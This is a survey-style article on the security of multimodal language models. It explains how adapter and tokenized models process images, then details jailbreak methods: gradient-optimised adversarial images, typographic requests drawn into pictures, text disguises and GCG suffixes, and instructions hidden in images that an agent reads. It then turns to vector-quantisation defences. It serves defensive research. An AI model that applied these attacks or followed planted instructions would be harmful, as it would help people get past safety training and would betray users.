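# Security of multimodal language models: vector quantisation and other defences against image and text attacks

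## How a multimodal language model takes in images and text

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that takes images, and sometimes audio or video, together with text. For example, a user can give it a photograph of a circuit board and ask which part looks burnt. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with violence. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model answer such a request anyway. Attackers can jailbreak a model with text alone, but using an image is often easier because of the form in which images reach the language model.

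Researchers have developed three kinds of defence. Some change how the image is represented, most directly by vector quantisation, which replaces each vector describing the image with the nearest one in a fixed list. Others train the model to withstand attacks, and others screen its inputs and outputs. Judging any of these defences requires a rough understanding of how the model gets from pixels to an answer.

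### One image through an adapter model

Most open models that read images are adapter models, which join a vision encoder to an existing language model through a small connecting network. The vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of vectors. The standard example is LLaVA, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Its successor, LLaVA-1.5, from *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), combines CLIP's image encoder with the chat model Vicuna, using a two-layer projector as the connecting network. CLIP is a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

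The encoder cuts a photograph scaled to 336 by 336 pixels into 576 squares of 14 by 14 pixels, 24 along each side. It turns the 588 numbers in each square (196 pixels in three colours) into a vector of 1,024 numbers, called the patch embedding. Because the encoder is a transformer, each patch embedding also draws on all the other squares, so a change to a few pixels in one corner can shift all 576 vectors. The encoder also produces a CLS vector, which summarises the whole image. Adapter models normally discard it, as Zhao, Li and colleagues note in *Q-MLLM* (2025), but their own defence uses it to recognise harmful pictures.

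The language model cannot use the patch embeddings as they stand, because its own word vectors have a different length and a different arrangement. The projector converts them. In the version of LLaVA-1.5 that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, it turns a table of 576 × 1,024 numbers into one of 576 × 5,120, and 5,120 is the length of that language model's word vectors. In symbols, with $F_v$ for the encoder, $F_p$ for the projector, $X$ for the image and $t_1,\dots,t_L$ for the vectors of the user's text:

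$$\{z_{\text{cls}}, z_1,\dots,z_{576}\}=F_v(X),\qquad h_i=F_p(z_i),\qquad y=F_{\text{LLM}}(h_1,\dots,h_{576},\,t_1,\dots,t_L)$$

The language model reads the image vectors and the text vectors as one sequence and generates the answer $y$. LLaVA puts the image before the question, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, too, the patch vectors sit in the context like any other token embedding, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

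The model also converts text into vectors. A tokenizer splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table then supplies one vector for each number. Text and image vectors both consist of real numbers, but text is usually called discrete because each text position can hold only a vector from the table. Images are called continuous because a patch embedding does not come from a table and changes slightly whenever the pixels change slightly. Each pixel value is limited to 256 levels, but a 336-by-336-pixel image has 338,688 values, and such fine steps hardly restrict an attacker. Whoever controls the image therefore controls 576 positions of the model's input and can fill them with vectors that no sentence could produce.

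The literature often calls projected patch embeddings "visual tokens". The name is unfortunate here, since it suggests a vocabulary where none exists.

### Adapter models now in use

Qwen3-VL still has the same three parts, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025): a vision encoder, a two-layer network that merges each block of two by two patch features into one vector, and a language model. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from several layers of the encoder into the corresponding layers of the language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists encoders of 150 or 550 million parameters for four of the family's five models. These encoders process images in 16-pixel squares, and a setting caps the number of image vectors at a value from 70 to 1,120.

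The connection between an image encoder and a language model can be small. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) trained a projector of 50 million parameters to join a 400-million-parameter encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model of 743 billion parameters, without changing the language model. In most current models, the encoder and language model are trained together on images and text.

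One recent variant drops the encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 takes raw squares of 48 by 48 pixels and maps each into the language model's space with a single matrix multiplication. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) identifies it and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the first large open-weight models to handle text, audio and images this way. The change probably matters little to an attacker, because the vectors are still continuous and the path from pixel to answer is, if anything, more direct.

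### Models that turn the image into tokens

A smaller group of models uses a separate vocabulary for images. A discrete image tokenizer encodes the picture as a grid of vectors, then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list called the codebook. The language model receives only the index numbers of the chosen entries and looks up a vector for each, as it does for words. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs*, survey the many methods of discrete tokenization.

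Meta's Chameleon is the model of this kind that security researchers have studied most closely. According to *MoMa* (2024), its tokenizer turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries, which are part of a 65,536-entry vocabulary shared with text. Each token stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels, reducing 6,144 bits of raw colour data to the 13 bits needed to select one of the 8,192 entries. The number of possible token grids is still very large, at 8,192 to the power of 1,024.

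When Rando, Korevaar and colleagues wrote *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024), Chameleon was the only open model family of this kind, but there are now others. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) present two Swiss models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters, that take a 512-pixel image as 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 131,072 entries, much larger than Chameleon's. They chose tokens for reasons of training rather than security. The model can learn from pictures without captions, by predicting the next image token as it would the next word, and the existing software for text needs few changes. *LongCat-Next* (2026), which presents another such model, acknowledges a widespread doubt about the approach, namely that representing a picture with a finite codebook loses information. Xu and colleagues also concede that specialised vision models remain ahead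 of theirs on perception. Both points are relevant to proposals to use quantisation as a defence.

The most widely used commercial systems are hard to place in either group because their makers say little about them. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) notes, for instance, that Google has not disclosed Gemini's architecture. Claims about how a given design resists attack are therefore based almost entirely on open models.

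### Refusal training

After pre-training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Developers then train it further on harmful requests paired with refusals, and on comparisons that favour the safer of two answers. The policies behind this training vary by company. Google's policies for Gemma 4 cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment.

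A language model writes its answer one token at a time, each time assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Refusal training teaches the model a tendency: after a harmful request, it is very likely to begin a refusal and very unlikely to begin a compliant answer. No separate component checks the request and blocks it unless a developer adds one, so an input that shifts the probabilities back far enough will make the model answer.

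In an adapter model, much of this tendency exists before the model is trained on images. LLaVA-1.5 started from an existing chat model. Its developers trained the projector on 558,000 image-caption pairs, then tuned the model on 665,000 instruction-and-answer examples. All of this training took about a day on one machine with eight processors. Zhao and colleagues attribute whatever resistance such models show to the text-based safety training of the underlying language model, and they argue that it carries over poorly to images.

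### The attacker

In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) sort 65 published works by the attacker's aim. They find that 21 cover attacks on safety training. The rest cover attacks that try to make the model answer wrongly, take over its behaviour with planted instructions, or corrupt it during training. A jailbreak attacker wants an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. The attacker can choose or alter the image and write the text, but cannot change the model's weights or training data.

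An attacker can have white-box or black-box access to a model. A white-box attacker sees the weights and can compute with them, as anyone who downloads Gemma 4 or Qwen3-VL can. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers, as a customer of a commercial service does. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access and 16 white-box; the others fall in between or mix the two. White-box access is the harder test for a defence, because an attacker who has the weights can also do everything that one without them can.

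An adversarial image is one whose pixels someone has optimised to change the model's behaviour. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets a value of 100 become anything from 92 to 108. This is about 3% of the range in either direction, which a viewer will usually miss.

Such a limit makes sense when the picture must look innocent, for example because a moderator will see it or because the attacker wants an unsuspecting user to upload it. A person who types a harmful question himself has no reason to disguise the picture, so for jailbreaks the unlimited case is the first to consider. Rando and colleagues accordingly set no limit, and Zhao and colleagues test limits of 8/255 and 16/255 as well as an unlimited attack.

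### Changing an image by gradient

The basic attack is an optimisation problem. Write $X$ for the original image, $\delta$ for the changes to its pixels, $t$ for the text and $y^{*}$ for an output that the attacker has chosen. He looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\ \log p_\theta\!\left(y^{*}\mid X+\delta,\,t\right)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The attacker changes the image, moving no pixel value by more than ε, to make the chosen output as likely as possible. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which the attack does not change. Jain and colleagues also give a looser version in which the attacker maximises the chance of any harmful content instead of one particular output.

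The gradient makes the search practical. For each of the 338,688 numbers in the picture, it gives the rate at which the probability of $y^{*}$ would rise or fall if that number increased slightly. Finding these rates by trial would take hundreds of thousands of runs of the model, but backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes them all in a single pass from the output back to the pixels. The attacker changes every value slightly in the direction that makes $y^{*}$ more likely, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats with a new gradient. The process resembles training, except that it adjusts the input and keeps the model's weights fixed.

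An attacker needs the target model's weights to optimise an image on it directly. Jain and colleagues explain that attackers without the weights either query the target repeatedly or optimise an image on a model they do have and hope that it also works on the target.

An attacker who follows gradients also needs every step between pixel and output to respond smoothly, as it does in an adapter model. Text has no such gradient because a word cannot be moved slightly towards another word. An attacker who optimises text therefore has to try substitutions, which Rando and colleagues describe as less efficient. Image tokens create the same obstacle for attacks on images. A small change to the pixels usually leaves the nearest codebook entry unchanged, so the gradient is zero. At some point a further change switches the entry to another, and the model's input jumps. The case for quantisation as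 a defence starts from this lack of a usable gradient, so it does not cover a harmful request written into a picture, which requires no gradient.

### Counting successes and failures

Studies often report three rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that obtain the harmful output. The defence success rate (DSR) is the share that fail, so the two add up to 100% when measured on the same attacks. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that the defence wrongly blocks.

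Suppose a tester sends 200 attacks to a defended model and gets a harmful answer to 30 of them. The ASR is 15% and the DSR is 85%. She then sends 500 ordinary pictures with ordinary questions, and the model refuses 20 of them, so the FPR is 4%. A model that refused everything would have a DSR of 100% but also an FPR of 100%, so the DSR is of very little use without the FPR.

Researchers also have to decide which answers count as harmful. Zhao and colleagues use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge this. Rando and colleagues use two judge models, one that marks unsafe answers and one that marks refusals. Their baseline for Chameleon shows how much the DSR depends on which judge's marks are used. They sent Chameleon 80 harmful requests with no attack. The judges marked 2.5% of the answers as unsafe and 77.5% as refusals, so at least 16 answers were neither. The DSR is 97.5% if every answer not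 marked unsafe counts as a success for the defence, but 77.5% if only refusals count.

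## How images and text are used to attack these models

An attacker who can send a model both images and text can put the harmful part of a request in either. Researchers have tried most combinations since 2023, and their attacks fall into five kinds.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker supplies | Where the harmful part is | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised pixels | An adversarial image and an openly harmful request | Text | White-box, or a similar model to optimise on |
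| Request in the image | A picture that spells out or illustrates the request, with harmless text | Image | Black-box |
| Toxic-image query | A harmful picture and a harmless question | Image | Black-box |
| Text attack | A disguised request, or a request with a searched suffix, with or without a picture | Text | Black-box for disguises, white-box for the search |
| Hidden instruction | A picture or web page that another person's AI agent will read | Image | Black-box |

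Only optimised pixels and searched suffixes call for gradients. Anyone with an account can try the rest.

### Optimised pixels

The attacker types the harmful request openly and adds an adversarial image that suppresses the refusal. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, took the idea from prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task by adjusting its input instead of its weights. They collected 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity as a whole. Then they adjusted the pixels of a single image $X'$ to make the model as likely as possible to write those sentences:

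$$\max_{X'}\ \sum_{i=1}^{66}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid X')$$

Although the formula contains no request, the finished image made the model comply with requests unrelated to the 66 sentences, including requests for help with murder.

The main test used MiniGPT-4, an early open adapter model built on the chat model Vicuna. The researchers wrote 40 harmful instructions in four groups, sampled ten answers to each and read them all. With an ordinary photograph of a panda, the model complied with 26% of the requests for attacks on identity groups, 49% of those for disinformation, 50% of those about violence and crime, and 20% of those expressing malice towards humanity. With an adversarial image whose pixels could be changed without limit, the rates were 79%, 91%, 84% and 63%, in the same order. When each pixel could change by at most 16/255 of its range, the rates were still 62%, 59%, 80% and 50%.

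MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, since it complied with up to half of the requests even without an attack. The result for a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat is more telling, because Meta had trained Llama 2 Chat much more heavily to refuse. Given 1,225 text openings that tend to draw out offensive continuations, this version of LLaVA wrote something toxic 9% of the time without an attack and 52% of the time with one.

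Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, aimed more directly at compliance. They paired 25 harmful requests $q_i$ with the openings of compliant answers $a_i$ and looked for one image, which they call an ImgJP, that makes all 25 openings likely:

$$\max_{X'}\ \sum_{i=1}^{25}\log p_\theta(a_i\mid X',q_i)$$

The image succeeded on 92% of 100 requests that had not been used in the optimisation, both with MiniGPT-4 (in its Llama 2 version) and with its successor MiniGPT-v2. When a separate image was optimised for each request, the rate was only about 77%. Optimising for several requests at once seems to push the search towards an image that weakens refusal in general.

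Niu and colleagues' count of successful attacks is generous, though, because it includes answers that partly describe the picture and answers that merely repeat or rephrase the request. When they optimised images on versions of MiniGPT-4 and then used them on MiniGPT-v2, 59% of the attempts succeeded by this count, but only 25% produced a direct harmful answer.

Both teams also made small changes to existing pictures. Qi and colleagues' attack kept most of its effect, but Niu and colleagues' success rate fell to about 12% on one model and 15% on the other, averaged over eight categories of request. The small size of the changes probably does not explain this drop on its own, because Niu and colleagues also attempted a harder task. Their single pattern of changes had to work on new pictures and new requests, whereas Qi and colleagues optimised and tested on the same picture of a panda.

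*Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) argues that adversarial images form connected regions, so an attacker who finds one successful image can move through its region to find many different ones. If this is right, a defender gains little by blocking known images. An attacker can also optimise an image on one model and use it against another, but this works less reliably.

### Requests drawn or illustrated in the image

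In a typographic attack, the attacker puts the harmful request in the image as text and keeps the typed prompt harmless. This takes hardly any computing. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) tested this attack on six open models with 500 questions on ten forbidden topics. GPT-4 wrote the questions from OpenAI's and Meta's published usage policies, and the researchers checked them. They sent each question five times and counted a success if any answer gave forbidden content. The average success rate was 44.8% for typed questions and 82.5% for the attack.

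The six models behind these averages differ considerably. The Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 went from 23.8% to 82.6%, a real loss of protection. A version with an older Vicuna went only from 83.4% to 85.2%, because it had refused so little to begin with. CogVLM had the largest increase, from 8.2% to 87.0%, but this overstates the damage because CogVLM had mostly misunderstood the typed questions. It often replied that the image did not contain the information, when there was no image.

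Gong and colleagues also took the attack apart, using 50 of the questions and three of the models. FigStep does two things to a request. It moves the request into the picture, and it recasts it from a question into an unfinished text for the model to complete. The success rates show what each step contributes:

| Form of the request | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
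| Recast request, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Plain question, drawn in the image | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Recast request, drawn in the image (FigStep) | 92% | 90% | 82% |

Neither step does much alone, except for recasting against LLaVA-1.5, but together they defeat all three models. The third row shows that these models did not simply follow whatever was written in a picture, which matters for the argument later on.

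An attacker can illustrate a request instead of spelling it out. MM-SafetyBench is a set of such attacks in 13 categories. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports that the benchmark's images were made by extracting keywords from harmful requests and having the image generator Stable Diffusion draw them. Illustration appears to be weaker than spelling the request out, as FigStep does. Gong and colleagues compared the two methods on MiniGPT-4, using 150 questions that the model refused when they were typed plainly. Pictures related to the question succeeded on 38% of the questions about illegal activity, compared with 82% for FigStep. The rates were 22% and 38% for hate speech, and 38% and 86% for malware.

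Attackers who have the model's weights can succeed even more often by optimising an image's pixels. *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs* (2025) compared illustrated requests with an optimised panda photograph on MM-SafetyBench, again with MiniGPT-4 as the target. On requests about illegal activity, the illustrations succeeded 45% of the time and the panda photograph 93%. The photograph also succeeded more often in the other 12 categories, although it was unrelated to any of the requests.

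### The same attacks on newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2023, which are now obsolete. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues repeated four of the attacks on two later open models, LLaVA-Next and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, with LLaVA-1.5 for comparison. The table below shows their defence rates converted into attack success rates.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-Next-8B | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
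| ImgJP, budget 8/255 | 41.5% | 34.3% | 29.6% |
| ImgJP, budget 16/255 | 45.6% | 44.4% | 42.0% |
| ImgJP, no limit | 73.8% | 46.2% | 42.7% |
| Qi and colleagues' attack, no limit | 50.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| FigStep | 57.0% | 37.8% | 32.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 35.2% | 38.4% | 23.7% |

Every attack worked less often on Qwen2.5-VL than on LLaVA-1.5, but each still succeeded on Qwen2.5-VL about a quarter of the time or more. The models would have given some of these harmful answers without any attack, as MiniGPT-4 did, so the table overstates the attacks' effect.

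Removing ImgJP's pixel limit raised its success rate by less than one point on Qwen2.5-VL, but by 28 points on LLaVA-1.5. An attacker with no limit has far more images to choose from, so the small gain on Qwen2.5-VL may mean that the search got stuck. If so, an attacker who searched for longer would do better than 43%.

Qwen3-VL has since replaced Qwen2.5-VL, and commercial systems add their own protections. According to Gong and colleagues, GPT-4V and GPT-4o already had tools that read the text in images and checked for harmful requests. To get past these tools, they devised a version of FigStep that splits the request into harmless-looking pieces. *Jailbreak Connectivity*, from October 2026, lists GPT-5.6 and Qwen3-VL among current models and still calls the safety training of multimodal models fragile. That judgement is about the field and doesn't show how often attacks succeed on either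 model.

### A harmful picture with a harmless question

Zhao and colleagues also treat it as an attack when a user sends a harmful picture and asks the model to describe it, without disguising or optimising anything. They took 10,631 pictures of alcohol, cigarettes, guns, knives, insulting gestures and bloody scenes from a collection called HOD, and 5,600 pornographic pictures from another called ToViLaG. They counted a refusal as a successful defence.

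By that measure the models had almost no defence. The average over the seven categories was 1.0% for LLaVA-1.5, 1.3% for LLaVA-Next and 1.2% for Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL did best on insulting gestures, at 2.6%, and worst on alcohol, at 0.0%. Unlike with the jailbreaks, the newer models were not clearly better than the older one.

It is less clear that a model should refuse to describe a photograph of a knife. Qwen2.5-VL refused 1.3% of the knife pictures and LLaVA-1.5 refused 0.4%, so both "failed" nearly every time. But a description of a knife gives nobody a dangerous ability, and a blind user who asks what is lying on the kitchen counter needs this answer. There is also little reason to think that anyone trained these models to refuse such a request, so answering it is hardly a jailbreak. Under Google's policies for Gemma 4, a detailed description of a pornographic picture could well count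 as sexually explicit content, but a description of a knife does not clearly fall under any of their headings.

The same photograph can belong to any of the other kinds of attack:

- If the picture also contains a written request for help with a stabbing, and the user types only that the model should follow the writing, this is a typographic attack.
- If someone has optimised the pixels and the user openly asks for help with a stabbing, the picture is an adversarial image and could as well show a panda.
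- If the user types a question about how to injure someone with the object in the picture, the harm is mostly in the text, and ordinary refusal training ought to catch it.

The subject of a picture does not determine whether a request is harmful. HOD and ToViLaG mix pictures whose description may break a developer's policy with pictures of legal objects that only some services, such as an app for children, would want to block. Those services need an image filter, and the lack of one does not mean that the model fails to refuse when it should. Averaging over all seven categories also favours a model that refuses to discuss knives and beer at all.

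### Text attacks, alone or with an image

Multimodal models inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them. One family of text attacks disguises the request in a form that the model can still understand but that its refusal training did not include. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that use role-play, nested fictional worlds, home-made ciphers, and requests split into parts that look harmless separately.

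Gong and colleagues tested text attacks on the 150 questions that MiniGPT-4 had refused. Nested fiction succeeded on 52% of the questions about illegal activity, 22% of those about hate speech and 54% of those about malware. Ciphers and translation into rare languages succeeded on between 0% and 6%, perhaps because a model of MiniGPT-4's size could not understand them.

A second family of attacks searches for a suffix, a string of tokens that the attacker appends to the request. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Like ImgJP, it tries to make the model begin its reply by complying. Because text is discrete, GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. It then runs the model on many of them, keeps the best and repeats the process. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish, so a filter for improbable text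 can easily detect it.

Reported success rates for GCG vary widely. Niu and colleagues ran it on Llama 2 and got 84% on requests that they had held back from the search. Gong and colleagues ran it on MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 as its language model, using 128,000 queries, and got 0%, 10% and 10% on their three topics. They had picked questions that the model refused when asked plainly, used a public toolbox with its standard configuration, and counted successes more strictly than Niu and colleagues. Each of these differences would lower their rates relative to the 84%, so neither study's results show how strong GCG is in general.

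Niu and colleagues also turned an image attack into a text attack. They joined an image encoder to Llama 2, optimised an image against the combination, and recorded the vectors that reached the language model. They then matched each vector to the most similar word vectors in Llama 2's vocabulary to produce strings of words. One such string succeeded on 30% to 34% of new requests, and trying up to 20 strings per request raised this to 93%. They compare this favourably with GCG's 84%, although GCG used only one suffix.

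The experiment has some bearing on vector quantisation, which makes the same kind of replacement. In the experiment, the replacement made any single attempt much weaker, but repeated attempts made up for the loss. A vocabulary of words differs from a codebook of image parts, so this result is only a reason to test quantisation carefully.

An attacker can also combine a suffix with an adversarial image. In *Align is not Enough*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first optimised the two separately on one open model and tried them on others. Image and suffix together succeeded more often than either alone, but the success rate dropped sharply on other models, even between two sizes of LLaVA. They attributed the drop to optimising each part without regard to the other. Their own method, which they tested on 17 open models, alternates between the two, adjusting the image to the current suffix and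 the suffix to the current image in each round. Because the image contributes to the attack, the suffix can also be shorter and less conspicuous.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In all the attacks described so far, the user wants the harmful answer. But when a model acts as an agent, looking at web pages, screenshots or documents to carry out a user's tasks, a third party can attack an innocent user by placing an instruction in something the agent will see. For example, a user might ask an agent to book a hotel, and a picture on the hotel's page might contain an instruction, in small print, for any machine reading it to send the guest's details to another address.

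Jain and colleagues explain that prompt injection exploits a model's general tendency to follow instructions, since the model may treat words in an image, or speech in a recording, as a command. They tabulate 65 works on attacks and weaknesses, of which 14 concern attacks on the control of a model's behaviour, a group that includes prompt injection. Liu and colleagues list one such attack, AdvWeb, which targets web agents. Its developers trained a separate model to write misleading prompts and needed only black-box access.

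Gong and colleagues distinguish injection from their own attack, FigStep. In FigStep, the user types a request for the model to act on the text in a picture. In an injection, the text in the picture conflicts with the user's request, and the attack succeeds only if the agent follows the picture instead of the user. FigStep's high success rates therefore show that models can read and follow text in pictures, which an injection requires, but they do not predict how often an agent would follow that text against its user's instructions.

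Refusal training offers little help against planted instructions, because they may be ordinary. Sending an email, for example, is harmless when the user asks for it. A defence has to track who gave the instruction, and neither checking for harmful content nor changing the image vectors does this.

### Two explanations

Researchers often give two explanations for the success of image attacks, and the defences are based on them. The first is that image vectors are continuous and therefore easy to optimise. The second is that developers did their refusal training on text, and it does not carry over to images.

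Qi and colleagues tested the first most directly. They gave a text attack the same 66 sentences and the same number of input positions (32) as their image attack, and let it use any words. The text attack took about 12 times as much computation but fitted the sentences less well than an image whose pixels could each change by at most 16/255 of their range. It raised compliance in three of the four groups of requests, though always by less than an image with no such limit did. In the fourth group, violence and crime, compliance fell from 50% to 24%.

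They also compare the number of possible inputs. A small picture of 224 by 224 pixels can take about $10^{362{,}507}$ values, while 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow $10^{128}$ combinations. This difference probably matters less than it seems to, because nobody could search through even $10^{128}$ combinations. The attacker needs guidance in both cases, and the gradient gives much better guidance for pixels than for words.

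Qi and colleagues note that no theorem guarantees the gap and that better search methods might narrow it. Niu and colleagues' results suggest that this has already happened. Qi and colleagues searched for text attacks with AutoPrompt, a method from 2020. In Niu and colleagues' comparison, AutoPrompt succeeded on 35% of new requests, GCG on 84% and the image attack on 92%. Discrete inputs therefore make attacks slower and more computationally demanding, but not impossible. Experiments on models that turn images into tokens are needed to show whether the same holds for those images.

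The best evidence for the second explanation is FigStep's comparison of the same recast request in two forms. The request succeeded on 60%, 30% and 0% of the questions when typed, and on 92%, 90% and 82% when the harmful part was moved into the image. Gong and colleagues also compared the vectors that the models' last layer produced for harmful and harmless questions on three topics. In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, the two groups were separate when the questions were typed but overlapped when they were drawn in images, possibly because the models no longer distinguished them. In CogVLM, the groups were not separate in either form.

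When Gong and colleagues drew the plain question in the picture, however, success rates stayed at 0%, 26% and 4%. They believe that a direct question is more likely to trigger a refusal, even inside an image, which would mean that some refusal training carries over. But the answers scored badly on fluency, so the models may just have been confused.

The near-zero refusal rates for toxic images, which Zhao and colleagues cite for the second explanation, are even weaker evidence. Refusal training on text does not stop a model from describing a knife when the user asks in words alone. If the model would have answered the equivalent text request, its answer to the image does not show that refusal failed to carry over from text.

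Neither explanation fully accounts for both kinds of attack. In an attack with optimised pixels, the harmful request is in plain typed text, where refusal training normally works, so a gap between text and images cannot be the whole reason the model complies. A typographic attack involves no optimisation, so it does not matter whether the image vectors are easy to optimise. Zhao and colleagues accept both explanations, and their defence has a separate part for each.

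The second one may also be too narrow. Nested fiction gets past refusals with text alone, which suggests that refusal training protects mainly against the forms of request it included, and that pictures are just one of many unfamiliar forms. If so, adding harmful pictures to the training should make typographic attacks fail more often but leave models vulnerable to other unfamiliar forms. The fall in FigStep's success from 57% on LLaVA-1.5 to 32% on Qwen2.5-VL is consistent with this, though the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

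If attacks succeed because the model represents images as continuous vectors, making that representation discrete should help against optimised pixels. Gaps in refusal training may also be to blame, which would be a reason to extend it. Screening doesn't depend on either explanation, because a filter that recognises a harmful answer can block it however the attacker obtained it.

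## Making the image representation discrete

Zhao and colleagues built a model called Q-MLLM to test whether image vectors from a fixed list are harder to attack, and presented it in February 2026 at NDSS, a security conference. It is an adapter model with two vector quantisers. One works on the 576 patch embeddings and is meant to stop adversarial images. The other works on the CLS vector, which summarises the whole picture, and is used to recognise harmful pictures. Training Q-MLLM requires no attacked images and hardly more computing than training an ordinary adapter model.

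### How vector quantisation works

A vector quantiser has a codebook of $K$ vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$, also called codes. It replaces an input vector $h$ with the nearest code:

$$q(h)=e_k,\qquad k=\arg\min_{i}\ \|h-e_i\|_2^2$$

The operation comes from VQ-VAE, a 2017 network that compresses pictures into codes and rebuilds the pictures from them. According to *Decoupling Vision and Language* (2026), later vision-language models refined the operation.

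Take a codebook with only three codes, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an attacker who can push an input vector to the right:

| Input vector | Squared distance to (0, 0) | Squared distance to (1, 0) | Squared distance to (0, 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.10) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | (0, 0) |
| (0.45, 0.10) | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.01 | (0, 0) |
| (0.55, 0.10) | 0.31 | 0.21 | 1.11 | (1, 0) |

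The push from 0.30 to 0.45 has no effect, because the language model receives the same vector as before. A further push of 0.10 crosses the boundary at 0.50, and the output jumps by a whole unit. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) describes the codebook as dividing the space into cells. Every vector inside a cell becomes the same code, but a vector close to a boundary can change code after a very small shift.

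A quantiser could hinder an attacker in three ways. Its output is constant within each cell, so changes that stay inside a cell have no effect and the attacker has no gradient to follow. It also restricts the image positions to the listed codes, so the attacker can no longer fill them with arbitrary vectors.

These effects are not equally reliable. Absorption depends on where the vector starts. At (0.49, 0.10), for example, a push of 0.02 is enough to change the code. The missing gradient hinders only attacks that need the exact gradient. The restriction to listed codes always holds, but how much it limits an attacker depends on how many combinations remain and what they can make the model do.

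### The two codebooks of Q-MLLM

Q-MLLM largely follows LLaVA-1.5, but keeps the CLS vector and passes it through the projector along with the 576 patch embeddings. Two quantisers follow the projector. One replaces each patch vector with the nearest of 16,000 patch codes, and the other replaces the CLS vector with the nearest of 128 summary codes. The language model then reads the 576 patch codes followed by the user's text. The summary code goes only to the check for harmful pictures.

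Choosing one of 16,000 codes takes about 14 bits, so the language model receives the picture as roughly 8,000 bits, compared with 2.7 million in the raw pixels. This still leaves about $10^{2421}$ possible grids of codes, far more than the $10^{128}$ texts that Qi and colleagues calculated for 32 words. The codebook therefore does not make the set of possible images small enough to check one by one.

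Zhao and colleagues trained two versions, one built on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and one built on Llama 3 with 8 billion. They also added quantisers to InstructBLIP, an older adapter model with a different encoder and connecting network, to see whether the defence works outside the LLaVA family.

### Training the codebooks

In the first of two training stages, they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector and the codebooks. They used the same image-caption pairs as LLaVA-1.5. The main objective is the generative loss, which is large when the model finds the correct caption improbable. For a caption with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, it is

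$$\mathcal L_{\text{gen}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid \text{codes, text},y_{<t})$$

This loss has to influence the projector, but the quantiser between them has a true gradient of zero, so Zhao and colleagues use an approximate gradient during training. The usual choice is the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient as if quantisation left its input unchanged. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) describes the same technique in a different application. An attacker who has the model can also use an approximate gradient.

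Two more losses bring the vectors and the codes closer together. Write $\mathrm{sg}[\cdot]$ for the stop-gradient operation, which tells the training software to treat a quantity as fixed. For a vector $h$ and its nearest code $e_k$, the combined quantisation loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{vq}}=\|e_k-\mathrm{sg}[h]\|_2^2+0.25\,\|h-\mathrm{sg}[e_k]\|_2^2$$

The first term is the codebook loss, which moves the code towards the vector. The second is the commitment loss, which moves the vector towards the code and has a quarter of the weight. In the toy codebook, the vector (0.30, 0.10) and the code (0, 0) have a squared distance of 0.10, so the loss is 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125. Training would pull the code to the right and up, and the vector to the left and down. Without these terms, nothing would pull the codes towards the image vectors.

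The last ingredient, the semantic loss, concerns only the summary code. It is the squared distance between the summary code $\tilde h_{\text{cls}}$ and a vector $H_{\text{caption}}$ that the language model produces in its last layer after reading the caption. Two pictures with similar captions should then receive similar summary codes, even if they share few colours or shapes. The complete objective adds everything up with fixed weights:

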